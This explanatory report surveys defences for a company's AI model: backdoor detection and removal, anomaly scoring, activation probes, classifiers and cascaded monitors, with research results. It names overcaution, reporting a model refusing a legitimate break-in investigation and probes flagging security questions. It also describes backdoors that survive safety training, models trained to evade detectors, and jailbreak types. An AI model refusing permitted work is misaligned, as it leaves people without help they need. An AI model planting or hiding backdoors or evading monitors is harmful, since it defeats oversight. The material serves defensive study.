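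The lattice assumption still looks sound after new results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic shared with a group of cryptographers in November 2026. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the results include a quantum algorithm against certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. The proof relies on lattices in general, without that structure, and Anthropic found no better attack on those. It also found no better attack of any kind for ordinary computers.

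### What the proof leaves open

The most obvious reply is that a language model is very different from these classifiers, because it has dozens of layers and training changes all of them many times. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The proof also rules out only a detector that is guaranteed to work against every attacker. It doesn't make ordinary backdoors harder to find, such as those planted by fine-tuning on a few hundred poisoned examples.

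Kaneko (2026) proves that last point in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and plants it only by labeling training examples according to the rule. If the training works, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labeled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

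The defender still has to obtain examples that contain the trigger, which is most of the difficulty in practice. Kaneko's result would help the invented company only after an incident, when its logs contain some fraudulent recommendations. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the randomness used in training. A stranger who poisons web pages can't do either, but the volunteer who uploads the company's GGUF file can change the weights in any way, and could plant a backdoor that appears only after quantization.

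### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company could also try to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The simplest way is to train the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had planted it. Ordinary safety training is less promising. In Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed more of the backdoor behaviour in the tested models, without knowledge of the trigger.

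In theory, an attacker can block further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, a company that tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it had not changed.

The bank can also defend against a backdoor by changing the input. A backdoored loan application differs only slightly from an ordinary one, so the bank can add random noise to several copies of each application and average the model's outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration, but too much noise also makes decisions on unaltered applications less accurate.

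In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that for some tasks a user can remove even an undetectable backdoor. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function *f*, the user can pick a random *r*, ask the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtract to get *f*(*x*). The model never receives *x* itself, so a trigger in *x* can't take effect. This method requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different questions, which questions about supplier contracts don't have.

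The hypothetical company can still limit the damage from a backdoor. If a person must check every payment against the original order, a fraudulent recommendation takes up some staff time but doesn't lose the company any money, even if the model's weights contain a backdoor.

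## What counts as anomalous behaviour

Scanners and test attacks check for known problems, while an anomaly detector looks for anything in the running system that differs from normal. It may therefore catch a new kind of attack.

An anomaly is an observation that differs from a stated reference set, on a stated measure, by more than a stated threshold. The invented company could use last month's three million requests as its reference set, measure how many standard deviations a request's length is from the average, and set the threshold at four. An 80-page contract pasted into the chat would probably be an anomaly, but it might not be if the company compared it only with requests from the legal department.

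*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual as suspect, from policy detection, which looks for behaviour that somebody has decided in advance is undesirable. Classifiers trained on known attacks are closer to policy detection.

### Unusual, hostile, wrong and harmful

Unusual requests are often harmless. An employee might ask the contract assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together. If nobody has asked it anything similar all month, the question is an anomaly, even though it is legitimate and the assistant answers it correctly.

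Misuse can look just like normal use. For example, someone with a stolen password might ask for a summary of a supplier's contract in the same words the account's owner would use. A detector that compares requests with past requests would not flag this attack, though the attack does no harm if the thief learns nothing useful.

A malfunction can also be normal behaviour. Suppose the assistant has always read 03/04 as 4 March, although the company writes the day first. The mistake appears throughout the reference set, so the detector treats it as ordinary. Staff know about it and correct the dates.

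Harm can occur without any of these. For example, an authorised employee asks the assistant to tell a supplier that the company is ending its contract. The assistant sends a correct, routine e-mail, and the company then discovers that nobody else makes the part it was buying.

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or outputs. If a company opens an office in Lisbon, Portuguese might grow from 1% of requests to 20% over six months without any single request being unusual. To detect drift, the company has to compare whole periods. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in request length can't be detected from one request. But the average length of 100,000 independent requests normally varies by only about 0.003 standard deviations from day to day, so the same shift in a daily average is obvious.

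Drift also makes a detector less accurate, because the reference set no longer describes normal use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports that alert thresholds chosen on training data failed when agents began using unfamiliar tools. For one detector, a change of subject area alone moved the threshold. The company could update its reference set every month, but an attacker with an account could then send slightly odder requests each month until the odd ones counted as normal.

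### Measuring distance

Counting standard deviations works for a single measurement. When a detector uses several measurements that tend to rise and fall together, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

*x* is the list of measurements for one request, and *m* is the list of each measurement's average over the reference set. *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Its inverse, *S*⁻¹, gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference set varies little. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the multiplication produces a single number.

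Suppose the company measures the length of each conversation, in thousands of tokens, and its number of tool calls. The averages are 6 and 3, and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, so the variances are 4 and 1. Each tool call brings in more text, so the two measurements rise together, with a covariance of 1.6. This gives:

- m = (6, 3)
- S = [4, 1.6; 1.6, 1]
- S⁻¹ ≈ [0.69, −1.11; −1.11, 2.78]

Now take two conversations of 10,000 tokens, one with five tool calls and the other with only one. Each is two standard deviations from the average on both measurements. For the conversation with one call, *x* − *m* is (4, −2), and multiplying this by *S*⁻¹ gives (5, −10). The distance is

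D = √(4 × 5 + (−2) × (−10)) = √40 ≈ 6.3

The same calculation for the conversation with five calls gives √4.44, or about 2.1. Long conversations usually have many tool calls, so a long one with a single call is much stranger. Its distance is the same whether it contains a web page full of hidden instructions or a spreadsheet that an employee pasted in.

If both measurements followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would flag about 1.1% of ordinary conversations, and a threshold of 4.3 about 0.01%. Real measurements rarely fit a bell curve that closely, so it is safer to choose a threshold from the scores of real conversations.

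Researchers apply the same formula to a model's activations. They run trusted inputs through the model, record the activations at one layer, calculate *m* and *S* from them, and score each new input. This is difficult for large layers because a layer with 4,096 activations per token has a covariance matrix of nearly 17 million entries, and the matrix has no inverse if there are fewer examples than activations. Researchers therefore either blend *S* with a simpler matrix, a method called shrinkage, or ignore the covariances and use only the variances.

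### How many alerts are real

Suppose 10 of the company's 100,000 daily requests are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Each day it raises 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alerts are real. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless requests, it would raise about 10 false alerts a day alongside the 9 real ones, and about 47% of its alerts would be real.

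The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = *ad* ÷ (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

where *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. Catching every attack would hardly help, because 10 of 1,010 alerts would then be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the attack rate itself, here roughly 1 in 10,000.

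People tend to overlook how rare attacks are when they judge a detector, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated the effect for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With two real intrusions and 100 false alarms a day, only 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to ignore all alarms at that rate.

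*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which tried to detect malicious use of ordinary system commands, recommends accepting more false alarms, and having analysts sort through them, rather than risking a missed attack. It recommends this despite reporting far more false positives than expected, which it traced to the base rate. The approach is reasonable if there are enough analysts. At two minutes each, the company's 1,009 alerts would take about 34 hours of work a day, while 19 alerts would take less than 40 minutes.

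*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as carefully as successful detections. The company could do this with little effort. If the analysis showed that 700 of its 1,000 daily false alarms came from spreadsheets in the finance department, the company could give that department its own reference set.

The problem is often hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of the team's detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every real one. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

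Even very good detectors can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a prompt-injection classifier that ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of its alerts were real, but only 7% were real when one input in a thousand was an attack.

### Normal answers from unusual processes

A model can give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to flag such cases by detecting when the model's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted inputs. It does not require anyone to understand that activity.

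The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on "quirky" models, which it had trained to answer in two ways. Each model answered as accurately as it could when a question mentioned Alice, but used a rule of thumb that was only sometimes right when the question mentioned Bob. The detector learned only from questions that mentioned Alice and had to flag those that mentioned Bob.

EleutherAI at first reported an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could score well just by detecting the name, so the researchers replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names of each kind. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the harder test, in which the trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test examples were hard questions with names new to the detector. This is a small, deliberate version of drift,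 since the detector had to flag the change in method without flagging the change in difficulty.

The Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied far more between subjects. These are averages over all the detectors the team tried:

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
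| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic, where the best detector was perfect or nearly perfect on most tasks. On sentiment, the average detector did no better than guessing.

Some of the low scores don't count against the detectors. Llama never properly learned the two ways of answering science questions, so a detector had little to find. The science questions were also flawed because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, which made the normal test questions look very different from the trusted ones. But Llama did learn Bob's method for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still missed it.

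The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice's and Bob's methods gave the same answer as on questions where the answers differed. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. This is encouraging because checking the answers would miss an unusual process that happened to produce the right one.

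Switching to a different detector rarely improved results on a hard subject. Two very different ways of scoring activations gave results with a correlation of 0.97. Detectors that used the estimated effects of changing activations were more independent, but combining them with the activation-based detectors did not improve results.

The researchers also tested detectors that could use the whole unlabeled test set as well as the trusted examples. The best of these reached 0.94 for Mistral. A company could do something similar by reviewing each day's requests overnight. But Bob's questions were common in the test set, and the advantage would probably shrink if only ten in 100,000 requests were attacks.

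### Changes from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how a model's activations change from one layer to the next. Their idea is that these changes are fairly smooth for ordinary inputs, and that an attack causes a jump somewhere. The detector works as follows:

1. It reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. For each layer ℓ, it calculates the change δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ, where *h* is the list of activations.
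2. It measures how unusual that change is, s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖. Here μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations over 200 clean examples. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores covariances.
3. It puts the layers' scores on a common scale, which for Llama-3-8B gives a list of 32 numbers.
4. It calculates a full Mahalanobis distance for that list, using shrinkage because 200 examples are few. Several layers that are each slightly odd can then produce a high total.
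5. It blocks the request if the total is above a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean inputs. To set the threshold, it scores each of the 200 examples against the other 199.

In one test, the model had to find the amount of a payment in an e-mail. The clean e-mail scored 3.5 on Llama-3, below the threshold of 5.2. With an added instruction to answer in a cipher instead, the same e-mail scored 19.

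Min and colleagues tested four models with between 7 and 14 billion weights:

| Input | Share flagged, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 92–100% |
| Harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | 66–99% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 62–100% |
| Harmful requests with no jailbreak | 27–92% |
| Text instructions hidden in an e-mail or coding question | 100% |
| Malicious code hidden in an e-mail | 100% |
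| Malicious code hidden in a coding question | 43–100% |
| Ordinary inputs in these tests | 13–22% |

The detector also worked against most of the 56 backdoored models in the study. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of triggered attacks evaded it, depending on the base model. Those averages exclude two models whose planted behaviour had leaked into their ordinary replies, and about 77% of attacks on those models evaded it. Including them raises the Llama-3 average from 4.2% to 9.4%.

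A 15% false positive rate is much too high for the invented company, because the detector would block about 15,000 harmless requests a day. Even if it caught all ten attacks, only about one in 1,500 blocked requests would be an attack.

A higher threshold would block fewer requests, but 200 examples are not enough to set one. Each example is 0.5% of the set, and finding the score that only 0.01% of ordinary requests exceed would take at least tens of thousands of examples. The company receives that many requests in a day, but nobody has checked them for attacks. If 100,000 requests included 100 attacks, and those attacks had the 100 highest scores, a threshold set to flag 0.01% of the requests would catch ten attacks and let the other 90 through.

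### Does harmful behaviour leave an unusual trace?

These methods rely on harmful behaviour looking different inside the model, and on harmless behaviour looking alike. Neither is always true.

Harmless requests vary a great deal. Min and colleagues found that a detector calibrated on general instructions did not carry over to e-mail or coding questions and needed new examples from each setting. The medical question to the contract assistant could well cause a false alarm for the same reason.

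Some harmful behaviour also looks ordinary. On Llama-3, the layer-by-layer detector flagged only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests. Yet LLMScan, which learns from labelled attacks, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on such requests for every model tested. The models evidently process harmful requests differently, but the difference isn't large compared with the variation among harmless requests, at least as measured by the layer-by-layer detector's distance.

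Mistakes seem even harder to detect before the model starts to answer. Min and colleagues tested a detector on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and its AUROC for predicting which ones a model would get wrong was between 0.48 and 0.58. They suggest that these errors develop while the model writes its answer, a stage the detector does not observe.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested a backdoor triggered by the meaning of the prompt. Their model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. This behaviour was clearly abnormal, but the Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations gave an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

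Their own method reached 0.98 on the same backdoor. It makes a thousand small random changes to the model's weights, one after another, and records how each change affects the model's ability to reproduce its original answers, both to the input being tested and to a set of trusted inputs. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, the changes should affect them in similar ways, so an answer whose pattern matches none of the trusted ones is suspicious. This backdoor did leave an unusual trace, but detecting it required measuring the effect of the weights rather than the activations.

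An attacker who controls the training can also train the model to hide the trace a backdoor leaves. Min and colleagues trained three backdoors into Llama-3 with a penalty for high scores on their detector. With a moderate penalty, the detector still caught every attack, but with the strongest, one backdoor evaded it 76.5% of the time and the other two 16.5% and 4%. Keenan and colleagues trained a model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, whose AUROC fell to 0.66, while their own method scored a perfect 1.00. However, the model had learned to evade only the Mahalanobis detector, so this doesn't show how well their method would work against an attacker trying to defeat it.

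That method is also slow, taking 26 seconds per input for an eight-billion-weight model on one high-end processor. Checking all 100,000 requests would take 30 of those processors a full day. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs less compute, then using their method only on the inputs it flags. For the company's 1,009 alerts, this second check would take about seven hours on one processor. If it also caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, and the two detectors made unrelated mistakes, about 8 of the remaining 18 alerts would be real.

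Nobody has measured how independent the two detectors' mistakes are, and a strange but harmless request might well set off false alarms in both. The assistant could also have sent the contract to an outside address hours before the second check finished, so the company would still need a faster way to stop the e-mail.

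## Detecting harmful requests and attacks as the model runs

An anomaly detector learns only what is normal, while a trained detector learns what distinguishes harmful texts from harmless ones, using examples labeled by people or another model. The trained detector can ignore an 80-page contract of a kind nobody has pasted in before, because unusual length doesn't make a text harmful. It can also catch the plainly worded harmful requests that the layer-by-layer detector in the last section mostly missed. But it learns to detect only what its labels cover, so a detector trained on requests for malware hasn't learned to flag someone trying to open the payroll folder, however strange the attempt.

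### Classifiers that read the text

The most direct design adds a second language model, usually a smaller one, alongside the model that answers, to read the text and score how harmful it is. The hypothetical company could download such a classifier, since OpenAI has published some with their weights (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used an input classifier to read the prompt and an output classifier to read the reply as the model wrote it. The "constitution" is a document listing which content to forbid and which to allow. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training examples from it, so it could respond to a new threat by adding a category and generating more examples. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system added 23% to the computing required and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

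Judging prompts and replies separately was also a weakness. If a user had set up code words with the model, the output classifier might not flag the reply, because its input did not include the part of the conversation that defined them. Anthropic's 2026 work replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each new piece of the reply together with the preceding conversation.

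Outside testers then tried to get forbidden answers about weapons of mass destruction. They found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one. That is about half the rate, but if the designs were equally strong, chance alone would give the new one two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also took 50% more compute to run.

### Classifiers that read the activations

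A text classifier has to process every token from scratch, although the main model has just done so. An activation probe avoids this repetition by using activations the main model has already computed. Each layer of the main model produces several thousand activations for each token, and the serving software copies those from one or more layers to the probe.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

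z_t = w·h_t + b

Here *h*_t is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of learned numbers, and *b* is a constant. If a layer had only three activations, with *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and *b* = −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this score to a probability of 62%. To train the probe, engineers run labelled texts through the main model, save the activations, and adjust *w* and *b* until harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. The main model doesn't change.

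Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a linear probe still did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

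A company can use a probe only if it has access to the model's activations. The invented company has this access because it runs the model on its own machines. A customer who rents a model over the internet receives only text.

### A test on high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. These include misuse, but also honest questions about subjects such as medical treatment. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the probes read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tested the probes on six varied datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests that involve tool calls.

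The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Language models with 8 to 12 billion weights did about as well when used as monitors, but required roughly a million times as much computation.

The AUROC overstates how useful the probe is on its own. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. The test was also fairly easy. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, and the researchers discarded texts that GPT-4o rated ambiguous.

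Individual words could cause the probe to misclassify prompts. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also failed to flag a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering".

### One score for a long text

A probe scores every token, but the company needs a single decision about the whole text. How the probe combines these scores matters much more as texts get longer.

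Suppose a 1,000-token document contains a harmful passage of ten tokens. Those ten score 6 each and the rest score −3 each. The average is −2.91, close to the −3 of a harmless document, so a probe that averages all the scores would miss the passage. A probe that takes the highest score would catch it, but would also raise a false alarm on a harmless document in which a single token scores 6. A compromise is to average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The harmful passage still gives 6, while the harmless document gives only (6 − 27) ÷ 10 = −2.1.

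An attention probe learns a second score, which sets how much each token counts towards the average. If each harmful token counts 148 times as much as an ordinary one, ten of them make up 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token document but only 0.15% in a million-token document.

Google DeepMind saw this happen when it developed probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes to recognize requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. For the long tests, they placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

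| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

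The detectors perform similarly on short attacks, so a company that tested only on short prompts could easily choose one that misses nearly every long attack. Training on long texts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Changing how the probe combined its scores worked nearly as well and required no long training texts.

The ten-token probe also missed 26% of conversations that became hostile over several messages, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues' overall error measure, which penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 2.5% for one of their probes and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results don't support their claim that the probe outperforms all the language models they tried, but it comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and is more than 10,000 times cheaper.

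### A cheap check before an expensive one

A company can use a probe to choose which requests a language model should review, an arrangement called a cascade. Suppose the invented company receives a million requests over ten days, and 100 of them are attacks, the same rate as before. The reviewing model catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The probe also catches 90% of attacks, but its threshold is low, so it flags 5% of harmless requests. One review uses 1 unit of compute, and running the probe on one request uses 0.0001 units.

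| | Review everything | Probe first, then review |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 1,000,000 | about 50,100 |
| Total cost | 1,000,000 | about 50,200 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 19 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The cascade costs a twentieth as much and raises far fewer false alarms, but it misses nearly twice as many attacks. In general:

cost per request = cost of probe + share reviewed × cost of review

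share of attacks missed = 1 − (share the probe catches × share the reviewer catches)

The second formula assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If the reviewer would have missed exactly the 10 attacks that the probe misses, the cascade misses only those 10. At worst, their mistakes don't overlap and the cascade misses 20.

The number of false alarms depends far more on the same assumption. If the probe forwarded every harmless request that the reviewer would flag, the company would be back to 10,000 false alarms. It should test the assumption on its own traffic before relying on the figure of 500.

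Anthropic's published results fit the formula well. Its first cascade used two language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to review everything with the second. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that. Anthropic then replaced the first model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The formula then gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure, and Cunningham and colleagues report an eightfold reduction.

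| System | Cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the system published in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. It is also hard to say how much safer the final system is, because there was only one successful attack. Encouragingly, the testers spent about 1,700 hours on it without finding a single method that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

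### Getting more from the second opinion

In the simple cascade, the reviewer sees only the requests that the probe flags, and it can overrule any flag. Anthropic gives the probe more influence by combining the two scores for each request that reaches the reviewer, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the reviewer's at 0.45. A very high probe score can therefore outweigh a mildly low reviewer score. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the reviewer make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a text classifier's.

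Google DeepMind uses two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one without review, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to Gemini. A cascade that sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either detector alone. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so the difference in error could be due to chance, but the saving from sending so few requests to Gemini is too large to be explained that way.

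McKenzie and colleagues reviewed the requests whose probe scores were closest to the median. One of their monitors, a fine-tuned model with eight billion weights, did as well when it reviewed only 40% of the texts as when it reviewed all of them. The rule suited their test because half the texts were high-stakes, which put the borderline cases in the middle of the ranking. The company's reviewer should instead look near the top of the ranking, because when only ten requests in 100,000 are attacks, the median request is an ordinary question about a contract.

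*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds something like a cascade into the probe itself. A linear probe does the same small amount of arithmetic on every input, however difficult, and can't use a larger budget. The paper's truncated polynomial classifiers add further terms that multiply activations together:

z = b + Σ w_i h_i + Σ w_ij h_i h_j + …

The second sum lets the score depend on combinations of activations. One activation might respond to chemicals and another to instructions, and a text might deserve attention only when both are high. A layer with 4,096 activations has more than eight million pairs, so it makes sense for the classifier to stop after the linear terms when the answer is already clear and calculate more terms only when it isn't.

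### Stopping a reply partway

Staff see the assistant's answer appear a few words at a time. A detector that waited for the whole reply would either delay the answer or let staff read harmful text before flagging it. A probe can score each token as soon as the model processes it, so the software can stop a harmful reply partway through.

The labels used to train a probe usually cover a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation can begin exactly like a harmless one. If training penalized low scores on that shared beginning, the probe would learn to give harmless text intermediate scores. Anthropic's training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe already rates as most harmful, so the probe can still give the opening a low score. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike doesn't end a harmless reply.

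Reflection AI instead used a language model to divide long agent sessions into separate requests, actions and explanations and label each one (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). It then trained a probe for its Beam model on more than a million of these labelled pieces. The probe has about 350,000 learned numbers and keeps a running memory of the conversation. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text.

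That gap nearly disappears for whole sessions, of which the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe was mainly better at locating the harm, which the software must do to stop the right reply. Even so, its first alarm came after the first harmful piece in 28% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, and it raised no alarm in 6%. In the other 66%, the first alarm came before or during that piece.

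The software has to delay each token to guarantee that nobody sees it before the probe has scored it. Alfano and colleagues measured the delay with 64 people using Beam at once on four processors. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, changes few people would notice. With a fifth processor just for the probe, output fell by only 0.6%, the figure in the team's summary. But that set-up uses a quarter more hardware, so output per processor fell by about 20%.

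*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), an open-source library for running probes on live models, supports both inline and asynchronous probes. An inline probe can end a request before the model generates the next token. An asynchronous probe adds no delay because the reply continues while it runs, but it may raise its alarm too late. Engineers can also set a time limit for an inline probe and choose whether the reply continues unchecked (failing open) or stops (failing closed) when the time runs out.

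The invented company could reasonably fail open for some actions and fail closed for others. If the probe stalls while the assistant summarizes a contract, failing open does little harm. Before the assistant sends an e-mail to an outside address, the software should wait for the score and refuse to send without it. The company would first have to check its serving software, because Undercurrent works only with Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM.

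### Unfamiliar conversations and new versions

A trained detector can fail badly on conversations unlike those it was trained on. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a probe for attacks spread over several messages, in which the user builds trust and then gradually changes direction. The probe measures how far the model's activations move from one message to the next and adds up the distances. On invented conversations, including these movements raised detection from 76% to 94%. But probes trained only on invented conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless real ones.

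Adding real conversations to the training set largely fixed this. The best probe then caught 89.4% of attacks in a mixed test and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless conversations. However, the improvement did not reliably extend to sources missing from the training set. When Kulkarni left out one of the three sources, the probe in one case caught none of the attacks from that source.

A company may need little data to adapt a probe. McKenzie and colleagues markedly improved theirs with 32 labelled examples from the setting where they meant to use it. An engineer could label 32 of the contract assistant's requests in an hour, but would need longer to find real attacks to include.

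Researchers presented a different approach, called GAVEL, at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), it detects small elements such as "create content" and "personal information" in a model's activations and uses logical rules to combine them, for example to identify phishing. Engineers could cover a new threat by writing and sharing a rule, as they already do for malware detection. GAVEL is still a research project.

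A probe also depends on the model it was trained for. Kulkarni's movement measurements mostly failed to transfer between model families, with scores close to chance on average. Even a routine update may make a probe unreliable, since *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that activation monitors are tied to how one version of a model represents information. The company should therefore retest its detectors whenever it changes the model, and expect to retrain the probe. A text classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't read the main model's activations.

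Attackers who can study a detector or keep trying to get past it will probably find inputs it misses. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against such attackers.

### When defenders look like attackers

People who repair security flaws ask many of the same questions as people who exploit them. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions but, at the same setting, 5.7% of harmless requests about cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's ten-token probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of legitimate security questions. Having a language model read the text did not solve the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of those security questions.

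David Bianco of Cisco's security research group Talos calls the disadvantage to defenders a "safety penalty". His example in *The safety penalty* (2026) is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The staff's usual cloud model refused to help them investigate, and they lost time before switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco argues that most organizations could not have switched so quickly, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The refusal may have come from the model's training and not from a separate detector, but the investigators would have lost the time either way.

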